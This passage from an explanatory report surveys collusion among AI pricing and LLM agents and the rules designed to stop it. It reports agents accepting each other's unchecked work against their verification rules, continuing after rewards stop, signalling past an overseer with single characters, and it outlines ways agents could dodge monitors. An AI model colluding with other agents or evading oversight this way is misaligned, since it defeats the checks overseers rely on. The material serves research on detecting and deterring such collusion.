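| Total | 3.20 | 3.40 | 2.80 |

If the game always stays good, cheating pays no matter how patient the agents are, because one lost round of cooperation costs only 0.80 and cheating saves 1. If the game gets worse, the cheat also loses 0.60 in the third round, when the agents help each other on poorer terms. With δ as the discount factor, loyalty pays when

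0.8δ + 0.6δ² ≥ 1,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.79. The forgiving rule would fail in the good game alone and in the bad game alone, but it works when cheating moves the agents from one to the other.

Under a harsher rule, where agents permanently stop helping after one betrayal, a discount factor of 0.56 would be enough to sustain cooperation in the good game, even if the game never changed. But, as with the cartels, it is hard to commit to a punishment that also hurts the punishers. If the game automatically gets worse after a betrayal, the cheat is worse off whether or not the other agents are willing to punish it.

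The deterrent depends on how the good game comes back. If it returned automatically after one round in the bad game, the agents would spend that round not helping each other, so the cheater would lose nothing extra. Changes unrelated to how the agents behave don't deter cheating, and the risk that an agreement will end at random makes cheating more tempting, as it did for the cartels.

The same kind of damage unsettles the commons because the group is large. When there are only two partners, each bears much of the harm it causes. In a large population, a single agent barely affects the resource and everyone shares the loss, so cheats keep spreading until the damage is severe. Designers can also keep a population from settling with a rule that changes the payoffs. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of bimatrix games* describes two sets of payoffs, neither of which alone lets cooperators and cheats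 coexist stably. With a suitable rule for switching between them, both strategies survive and their shares oscillate indefinitely.

A changing environment unsettles a population most when it responds late to what the agents do and harms them all alike, or when it changes on a schedule they can't influence. It tends to steady the population when it responds quickly, when agents can observe the change and adjust at once, or when the damage falls on the agent that caused it.

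## Does changing the reward, the partner or the memory end collusion between AI agents?

Pricing programs trained by trial and error usually stop colluding when they get a new partner, at least until they have had a long time to learn again. LLM agents seem to be different. In an experiment from October 2026, agents that had colluded often kept breaking the same rule after their reward stopped, even with a new partner that refused to join in. Erasing both agents' whole memory ended collusion in all three models tested, and so did making the rule possible to follow.

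### Pricing programs with a new rival

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing programs by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program could charge any of 20 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous round. It in effect learned a table that gives its next price for each of the 400 possible combinations. Training took more than two million rounds on average. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, the trained pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs.

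The researchers then switched off learning and matched programs from separate training runs. The runs differed only in their random numbers, yet profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the programs played.

In an invented example, programs A and B have settled on a price of 1.80, and programs C and D on 1.90. If A is then paired with C, they start at 1.80 and 1.90, a combination that neither original pair settled on. Their tables may then set prices of 1.55 for A and 1.70 for C, another unfamiliar combination. B's responses would have brought A back to 1.80 because their tables developed together, but C's table developed with D's, so C's responses may not. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that even pairs with the same high price could respond to a price cut in very different ways.

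Programs that keep learning can restore collusion, but slowly. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery time in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds. That is four weeks for sellers that reprice every minute and more than a century for sellers that reprice daily.

Simpler programs can collude with unfamiliar rivals. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, some of the higher-cost sellers still learned to charge high prices and kept doing so against new rivals. These programs had only 20 situations to learn, which left much less room for habits that suit only one partner. The researchers therefore advise regulators to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs.

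### Leaving would pay, but nobody tries it

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the rematching test with 1,024 pairs. Collusion, measured on a similar scale based on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when the programs were matched with new partners. The paper also examined what had sustained collusion in the original pairs.

Collusion between pricing programs is usually explained by punishment. If an experimenter forces one program to cut its price for a round, the other cuts its price too, and then both return to the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw this pattern in nearly every pair. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program also cut its price when the experimenter forced a price rise, which punishment doesn't easily explain.

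The one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but a program could do better with a longer plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible reply to each partner's fixed table and found that it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy, so these pairs are not stable coalitions. They last because the programs stopped experimenting before finding a more profitable strategy.

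Keeping the same partner also affects profits while the programs are still learning. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned learning sellers to keep one partner throughout training or to change partners regularly. Keeping one partner raised average profits during training by 27% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits.

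Prices rose about as much when the sellers couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. This may be because two programs that always meet learn from the same rounds. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at that moment, and both may come to overrate whatever they were charging. About half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this idea were right.

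A marketplace could use this result by reshuffling which sellers compete with each other, but the benefit might not last. When sellers could see their rivals' prices, as they can on most websites, the difference between the two groups was no longer detectable by the end of training.

### Mixed models and more sellers

The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* changed the mix of agents instead of replacing one partway through. The main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each pairing played ten games of up to 1,000 rounds:

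| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| Two patient LLM agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |

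The researchers set each agent's patience by putting a discount factor in its prompt, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. In theory, one impatient seller is enough to end a cartel. In this experiment, having one impatient agent removed only about half of the price rise, because the patient agent kept its price up to avoid a price war.

A newer model, GPT-5-mini, kept prices higher still. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, and a patient agent with a short-sighted one charged 36 per cent more. The 57 per cent figure is hard to explain as profit-seeking because it is well above the price a perfect cartel would choose. Two short-sighted agents charged 29 per cent below the competitive price, which is also a mistake for an agent seeking immediate profit. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion brought their price down to the same low level,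 but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add that instruction. There were only five games of each kind.

The study also raised the number of patient DeepSeek agents from two to five. It measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. The next table uses the study's demand formula to work out the competitive and cartel prices for each number of sellers:

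| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Cartel price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Adding sellers made collusion harder, but only once there were at least four. Three sellers charged exactly the cartel price and took hardly any longer than two to agree on it. Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest of their final prices was on average a quarter of the way to the cartel price.

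Luo and colleagues modelled firms that expect to meet unfamiliar rivals, with each firm choosing what kind of trained agent to use and how quickly it should adapt. When firms had equal costs, at least one equilibrium of these choices led to collusion, whether the agents used Q-learning, an LLM or a third learning rule. Unequal costs made collusion much weaker among Q-learners. LLM agents with a more collusive history tended to restore collusion even after a rival had exploited them, which suggests that an agent's memory can matter more than its current rival.

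### One seller who won't go along

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) shows that one seller who sets prices by hand can bring down the price for everyone in a market where all the other sellers use AI agents. In the paper's model, N sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller wins all the customers. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game that can hold the price at 1. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have.

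Take ten sellers that share the market equally, so that each earns c = 1/10 per round. In equilibrium nobody gains by changing strategy, so the seller that switches still earns at most c. If it had always charged some price p, it would have won every round in which all its rivals charged more than p. Those rounds can therefore make up at most a fraction c/p of the total, or else charging p would have earned more than c. Adding up these fractions for every price from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the average market price:

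c + ∫ (c/p) dp = c(1 + ln(1/c)),

where the integral runs from c to 1. With c = 1/N, the limit is (1 + ln N)/N. That is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that a limit of this order holds whenever the seller that switches was earning no more than the median profit.

If M sellers switch, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do. That limit is about 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five.

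One seller's switch does not always lower the price much. With only two sellers, the price can stay as high as 0.85. If the most profitable seller switches, the price may hardly fall at all, because the other sellers' threats may be aimed mainly at one another. The result for a single seller also assumes that the AI agents keep to their old strategies. If they notice the change and adapt, the price can stay near 1 in a market of any size. LLM agents may be able to adapt this way, since they read their rivals' past prices and can revise their plans every round, but Collina and colleagues did not run experiments.

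### A rule that two agents cannot follow

LLM agents also collude in settings other than pricing. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, devised a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, check each other's work. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used this game to test what keeps collusion going.

In each episode, Alice and Bob each test a different piece of Python code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules require each verdict to be based on the other agent's complete log, which is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. The log never fits in the messages, so the rules always require rejection.

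Accepting a partner's work earns more points on average than rejecting it, as long as agents are right more than half the time. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the truth about its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner's verdict matches the truth about the agent's work. Let p be the chance that a piece of work is correct. The agent's verdict then earns 10p on average if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects.

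An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept each other's work, which Shi, Zhang and Yang found in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to do this, and sometimes one of them privately decided that a summary was good enough. This is collusion in the sense that both agents break their rules. Unlike members of a price cartel, though, neither agent is tempted to betray the other, because accepting earns it a higher reward whatever its partner does.

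### Stopping the reward

Cahyono let pairs of agents play with the reward until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted, and then saved everything they remembered. Cahyono could resume each saved history many times with one thing changed, so every pair served as its own comparison. Fifteen histories came from each of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. From these 45 histories and some comparison pairs, Cahyono ran 1,325 continuations, most of them five episodes long.

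The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

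The agents had read the notice that the reward had ended. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." Pairs that had openly agreed to collude did not stop any sooner than pairs that had gradually begun colluding without an open agreement.

To check whether these models would accept unchecked work anyway, Cahyono had 15 new pairs of each model play ten episodes without any reward. None of the episodes was collusive.

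Alternatively, the agents may simply repeat what they did before. To test this, Cahyono cut each history off before its first collusive episode, leaving mostly rejections, and announced that a summary would now be enough. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so a record of rejections did not make them keep rejecting. The test is weaker for DeepSeek, whose pairs colluded so early that their histories contained only about two rejections on average.

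### Replacing one of the agents

Cahyono then erased one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unchecked work, so no pair colluded again. The agent that kept its memory still accepted unchecked work in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did so less often than with the old partner, so a partner that follows the rules may have some influence. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

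With the reward still running, the newcomer always began by rejecting, but collusion often returned within five episodes:

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

In GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion developed more often when a new agent was paired with an experienced colluder than when both agents were new. The newcomer still had to learn from the reward that accepting was the better choice, but its partner was already accepting. DeepSeek agents start colluding so readily that a colluding partner could hardly speed them up.

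Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer used a different model. It returned least often between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, in 13 of 30 runs, and most often when the newcomer was a DeepSeek agent. An operator who replaces one colluder but leaves the reward in place should therefore expect the replacement to collude too.

### Erasing part or all of the memory

Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history. Erasing one part of them usually did not:

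| What both agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Private reflections mattered least for GPT-6-Luna, although one might expect an agent to keep its intention to collude there. Without their past messages, Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to collude continued to do so in 96 per cent of episodes, compared with 22 per cent for pairs that had never made an agreement. The agreement probably remained elsewhere, such as in the reasons for their verdicts.

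A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that agents keep colluding after the reward stops because they remember the rewarded episodes. Agents that could remember only the last five episodes colluded in 24 per cent of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with their full memory stayed at 72 per cent throughout. As unrewarded episodes gradually replaced rewarded ones in the shorter memory, collusion faded, even though the agents had at first repeated it without a reward.

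### Making the rule possible to follow

In the last main test, Cahyono planted faults in Bob's work and told the agents that complete logs could now be sent. Although no monitor had caught anyone, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents without memories never accepted it.

This was the most reliable remedy, but the test was easy to pass. Once the logs arrive, accepting sound work no longer breaks any rule, so part of the collusion ends by definition. The colluders may also never have been willing to accept bad work. In a separate pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents accepted work in only 2 of 27 cases after their partner had admitted that it might be wrong. When an auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, none of them lied, although an honest answer lost their partner 10 points. They broke only one rule, which they couldn't obey and still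 earn much.

### Other tasks and two failed markets

Whether collusion continues after agents are told that the reward has stopped may depend on the task. Cahyono repeated most of the tests with five GPT-6-Luna histories in which the agents searched a database instead of checking code. When the reward stopped without notice, the agents again kept colluding, in 12 of 25 episodes. When they were told, they colluded in only 1 of 25, compared with 56 per cent for the same model on the code tasks.

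Two attempts to repeat the experiment in markets failed. In the first, two GPT-6-Luna sellers competed on price. Collusion formed in three of five markets, and replacing one seller disrupted it. But the new sellers started with prices above the cartel level, so prices rose instead of returning to competitive levels.

The second market was an auction with five buyers and five sellers. Only one of five sessions reached a price clearly above the competitive level, and afterwards every session kept its last price whatever Cahyono changed. Even sellers whose memories had been erased copied that price from the public record of trades. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so undercutting the others would have gained it nothing. In both markets, new agents did not compete by default, and Cahyono could not tell lasting collusion from inertia.

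The main results are also limited because they come from one game, and only from pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded episodes, which may be the pairs least inclined to stop. DeepSeek and Gemini were so close to 100 per cent that smaller effects could not show. The agents also kept a full transcript, whereas many working agents keep only summaries or look up old records when they need them.

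### Does collusion stop when it no longer pays?

According to the discount-factor condition, agents cooperate only while the future gains outweigh what they could get by cheating now. The penalty test looks like a clear failure of this prediction, since most pairs went on accepting after it began to cost them 10 points. But accepting still paid, if the agents did it together. Suppose that 90 per cent of work is correct. With the penalty, an agent's average points per episode are:

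| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 8 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which accepting is the cooperative choice, and a discount factor of 0.25 is enough to sustain joint acceptance. Joint acceptance would be worse than joint rejection only if the penalty exceeded 16 points, so the behavior of pairs that kept colluding under a 10-point penalty may be consistent with the theory.

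However, payoffs can't explain the effect of the audit message. GPT-6-Luna responded far more to being told what it had done wrong than to losing points for it. The penalty was 10 points with or without the message, but the model's collusion fell to 19 per cent with it and only to 66 per cent without it.

Payoffs also can't explain what happened when the reward stopped. Accepting and rejecting then both earned nothing, and the instruction to follow the rule was still in place. Agents that had never received a reward followed the rule. Agents that had been rewarded mostly did not, but they went back to following it if their memories were erased. Cahyono explains this by arguing that the colluders had come to believe a summary is enough evidence, and that this belief doesn't depend on who the partner is or whether there is a reward.

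The trained pricing programs depart from the theory differently, by staying together even when leaving would be more profitable. If such a program resumes learning, it may discover the better strategy on its own. An LLM agent in Cahyono's game had nothing similar to discover once the reward stopped, because no result showed that accepting was a mistake. A stricter test of the theory would put LLM agents in a partnership that one of them could profit from betraying, and then remove the reason to stay loyal.

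## Which rules can a designer set to keep alliances from forming?

A designer can limit what agents learn about one another, fine them for acting together, reward them for reporting their partners, or keep changing who takes part. Competition authorities have tried all of these on companies. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort such rules into five groups and suggest versions for AI agents:

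| Group | For people and companies | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools or messaging, exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, payment for tips | Immunity for the first agent to report, agents rewarded for finding collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids and prices | Logs of messages and actions, overseer agents, random audits |
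| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on price announcements, easier entry | Restricted messages, delayed data, a changing mix of agents |
| Governance | Independent observers, signed declarations, staff rotation | Outside audits, staged release, rotation of models and partners |

Idowu and colleagues did not test these rules. Other researchers have tested some of them, mostly in simulated markets, and found that limits on communication work less well than one might hope. Fines and rewards have usually worked better.

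### What agents can see and say

Cartel members need to check that their partners are keeping to the deal. This is easy in an open auction, where every bidder sees the others' offers and can retaliate at once. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who argued in 2002 that open auctions are especially vulnerable to collusion for this reason. With sealed bids, each bidder submits one secret offer, so a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before its partners notice. If the buyer publishes the winning bid, the partners can still punish the cheat in the next auction.

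Authorities can also restrict price announcements. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling to one another by announcing non-binding future price rises. In 2016 it made them stop the announcements but did not fine them. Such restrictions have a drawback, because open information about prices also helps to expose corruption.

For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying or averaging the data that each agent receives about its rivals. Suppose sellers learn of a price cut only after k rounds. A cheat can then take the whole market for k rounds instead of one, and the condition for a lasting cartel of n identical sellers becomes

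δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A four-round delay therefore raises the discount factor δ that the cartel needs as much as competing only every fourth round would. But agents that reprice every minute play 1,440 rounds a day. If they discount future profit only at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a dollar of profit a day later is worth δ¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.9999 dollars, to them now, so a one-day delay would hardly weaken their cartel. The delay also has no effect if sellers can tell from their own lost sales that somebody has cheated.

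Agents barred from sending private messages can still watch one another's prices. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

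Anthropic counts the price matching as collusion too. Identical prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs can end up at the same price. But agents that can match a price to the penny can also see when someone undercuts it, and a website can hardly hide prices from sellers while showing them to customers.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much messages raise prices. Five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents, traded metal for 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot per round. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages. In others, the sellers' instructions included a warning from their chief executive that they would be decommissioned if they didn't keep healthy profit margins.

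| Conditions for the sellers | Average price (dollars) | Total profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Messages raised the average price by less than 3 dollars, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The messages also seem to have cost the sellers money. Judging from the averages, sellers with messages sold about 43 lots out of a possible 150, and those without sold about 80, because buyers often refused the higher prices.

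The overseer scored the sellers' messages every round. Once it gave the highest score for collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some kept signalling with single characters, such as "~", which could mean keeping prices the same, and "↓", which could mean lowering them. Prices still fell. But when the sellers were also under pressure to make a profit, the overseer made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues point out that sellers under pressure may each have held out for a high price without colluding. Either way, a company could cancel the effect of a regulator's warning by giving its agent a harsh enough profit target.

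Monitoring also has to distinguish agreement from coincidence. Idowu and colleagues describe statistical models that were trained to detect bid-rigging in one country and then detected it in others. Agents built on the same language model are harder to judge, because they often behave alike without agreeing to. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. A monitor that treated matching behaviour as proof of collusion would wrongly flag many agents.

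### Fines

A fine deters collusion if it costs an agent more on average than colluding brings in. Suppose that colluding earns an agent 5 more per round than competing does, and that it has a 10 per cent chance each round of a fine of 20. The fine costs it 2 per round on average, so colluding still brings in 3. To deter the agent, a regulator would have to raise the fine to at least 50, or the chance of imposing it to at least 25 per cent. In general, a fine is large enough if

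pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of punishment, S is the loss it causes, and Δπ is the gain from colluding.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced rules with a written ban. In its simulated market, two firms run by LLM agents each decide how much of two goods to produce, and the price of a good falls as its output rises. The firms often collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and fines.

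A program without a language model imposed the fines. It checked public data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating the market for a good. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of 200 dollars. In the worst cases, it suspended the firm from the market. A firm could reduce its penalties by competing normally again.

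Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rules, 44.4 per cent with a written ban and 5.6 per cent with fines. The ban did not reliably reduce collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it. A similar instruction did lower prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, so written bans can work in some settings.

The threat of a fine was seldom enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first fine, 35 per cent of profit, was also fairly mild. A firm certain to pay it would still gain from colluding if collusion had raised its profit by more than about 54 per cent.

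Fines largely ended market division, but the results don't show that they restored competitive prices. The researchers scored collusion by how much each firm specialised and how much it dominated a good, which the program also monitored. If two firms cut their output of both goods equally, they would raise prices and still score as competitive. The firms' total profit fell by only 16 per cent, and some of that fall probably came from the fines.

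Fines may also work better on agents that have not yet begun to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program was in place from the start. In the code-checking game, Cahyono introduced a penalty only after agents had begun to collude, and most pairs continued.

For agents that learn by trial and error, a regulator could require a penalty in the learning rule itself. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested this on two competing platforms, each of which used Q-learning to set one price for buyers and another for sellers. For each of the two prices, the penalty was

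ρ × max(platform's price − average price, 0),

where ρ sets how severe it is. If one platform charged buyers 3 and the other charged 2, for example, the dearer platform would lose 0.5ρ.

When users strongly valued having other users on the same platform, the platforms' profits without the penalty were more than 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. A penalty ρ of about 0.2 or 0.3, depending on which other users people valued, lowered this to about 30 per cent. Profits also reached about 30 per cent when users didn't care who else had joined, so a penalty of this size removed only the extra collusion that arose when users valued each other's presence.

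Two platforms that charge the same high price pay no penalty, because neither is above the average. The rule therefore probably works by penalizing the first platform to raise its price, and it might do little against a cartel whose members already charge the same price. The platforms in these tests also had a discount factor of 0.05, below the 0.5 that two identical sellers need to sustain collusion in the standard theory. Chica and colleagues think the platforms had still learned to collude, but more patient agents might respond differently to the penalty.

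### Rewards for reporting a partner

Leniency programmes give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and fine the others. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission gave smaller reductions to companies that cooperated later.

Immunity alone may not be enough to make an agent confess. Take two agents in the situation above, where each gains 5 a round from colluding and has a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 20. Let δ be 0.8. If a fine doesn't end the collusion, staying silent for good is worth

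3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.8² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15.

If one agent confesses, the collusion ends, its partner pays 20, and both earn nothing extra from then on. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being first:

| An agent's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 15 | −20 |
| Confess for immunity | 0 | −10 |
| Confess for immunity and a reward of 16 | 16 | −2 |

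With immunity alone, an agent will confess only if it thinks its partner is more than 60 per cent likely to confess. Joint silence and joint confession are therefore both equilibria, and leniency depends on making the members distrust one another. A reward above 15 removes the silent equilibrium, because confessing is then better whatever the partner does. If a fine would end the collusion, silence is worth only 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 10.7, so a smaller reward is enough.

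The partner's fine of 20 could pay for the reward. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could exploit rewards by taking turns colluding and reporting. In this example, a pair that colluded for one round would gain 6 after expected fines. If one agent then reported the other, the pair would receive 16 and pay 20, leaving it 2 ahead. If the reward were more than 20, agents could profit by forming a cartel just to report it.

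In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme that rewards robots and other agents for reporting planned collusion. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first to report a plan with valid evidence receives the deposits of the others involved, but reports made after the harm has begun earn nothing. To discourage false accusations, the reporter must put up a second deposit, which it loses if the accused don't go on to behave as it said they would.

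If n agents collude and each has paid a deposit of D, the reporter receives (n − 1)D. Reporting therefore pays at least as well as colluding when

D ≥ G/(n − 1),

where G is what one colluder would earn. Pairs are the hardest groups to break up, because there is only one other deposit to collect. A pair needs a deposit as large as G, while a group of five needs only a quarter of that.

Liu and colleagues simulated ten LLM agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. With no deposit, every model colluded all the time. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the payment for one task, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped at 2,000. Both deposits were far below the 50,000 that the theory requires in its worst case, where two agents take all 1,000 tasks.

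The reward and the reporter's anonymity both reduced collusion. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised collusion from 53 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.4. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised it from 63 to 85 per cent for DeepSeek. Without a reward, DeepSeek's collusion rose again when deposits were very large, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000.

The scheme's anonymity protects a reporter less from fellow colluders than from outsiders. It uses a digital signature that could have come from any of the ten agents, so an outsider has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing who reported. But if only two agents knew about the plan, the one that didn't report it knows who did. Colluders could therefore still require deposits from one another and keep the deposit of a member that reports them. In a group of five, each betrayed member would have four suspects.

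Trained pricing programs only set prices, so they can't confess to colluding. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee that treats a price cut as the confession. The rule guarantees the first program to cut its price a certain revenue if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, the programs then race to cut first and the guarantee never has to pay out. This should work if prices stay high because retaliation would make a price cut unprofitable. It might do much less for the Q-learning pairs that kept colluding because they had stopped experimenting, since they would never try a price cut and learn of the guarantee.

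LLM agents can report what they have done, but they may not recognise it as collusion, so they may see nothing to confess when offered immunity. Direct questions may sometimes reveal more, since the colluders in the code-checking game answered an auditor honestly.

### Who takes part

New competitors can break up a long-standing understanding among existing ones. According to research that Idowu and colleagues cite, the French mobile phone companies Orange, SFR and Bouygues avoided offering cheap plans until 2012 so as not to draw customers away from their expensive ones. When Free Mobile entered the market, all three launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. This is a single case, and a cheap new rival would have put pressure on prices even if the three had never coordinated.

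A newcomer makes a cartel harder to sustain even if it joins, because each member's share shrinks. If it stays outside and undercuts the members, they have little profit left to protect. A marketplace could therefore make it easy for new agents to enter, or introduce some itself. But the newcomers have to keep competing, and in Cahyono's game many replacement agents soon learned to collude while the reward continued. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing AI systems with different designs and training, because they would be less likely to settle on the same strategy.

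Rotation is a less direct way to change who takes part. Public agencies often move inspectors between posts to keep them from adopting the views of the companies they regulate. Idowu and colleagues propose similarly rotating AI agents' partners, their model versions and the agents that oversee them. The human practice best supports rotating the overseers, because inspectors oversee companies rather than compete with them. For example, if one agent reviews another's code, a designer could assign a different reviewer to each piece of work, so that neither agent can count on a returned favour.

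Rotation also makes honest work harder, since partners that know each other's habits may work faster. A designer could limit this problem by rotating only the reviewers and keeping working teams together.

### Why the same rules may fail on software

Rules for companies assume that somebody is responsible. In Australia, a court fined the waste companies Bingo A$30 million and Aussie Skips A$3.5 million for agreeing on prices, and banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years. If two AI agents collude without instructions, the developer of the model, the company that deployed it or the operator of the marketplace could be responsible. Fines based on market data, like those of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, avoid the question of intent but could also punish firms that specialise because each is better at making one product.

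A penalty also has to stay attached to the agent that broke the rule. The World Bank banned the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years, and a company can't easily escape such a ban by becoming a different company. But a developer can copy a penalized agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

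A deposit avoids part of this problem, because the operator loses the money whatever name the agent uses. But a deposit can also be too large. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models markets where AI agents put up a deposit, notes that this money can't earn anything elsewhere. If those lost earnings exceeded the fee for honest work, a larger deposit could make honesty less attractive. The model's assumptions rule this out, and the paper leaves the case for future work.

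Strict rules, such as a ban on coordination, can also prevent useful cooperation because they don't distinguish it from harmful collusion. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, colluding agents let one another go first in the queue for tasks, at the expense of the rest. The system completed slightly more tasks overall, between 71.7 and 73.5 per cent instead of 70.5 per cent. Reporting the colluders made access fairer but eliminated the extra output. When colluding pairs physically blocked other agents instead, completion fell to 62.3 per cent, and reporting them restored it.

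Limits on messages are especially likely to do harm, because agents that share a fishery or a codebase often need to talk to avoid ruining it. These limits can also weaken other safeguards, since an agent that can't send a full message may be unable to report its partner, and an auditor has less to read.

Agents may also learn to get around the rules. If a monitor looks for identical prices, they can add small random differences, and if it reads their messages, they can signal through the timing or order of their actions. Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing at random, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect a check, and repeating some interactions without communication to see whether the coordination continues. Most of the experiments here gave agents little chance to adapt, but Agrawal and colleagues' sellers were sending one-character signals within only 30 rounds.

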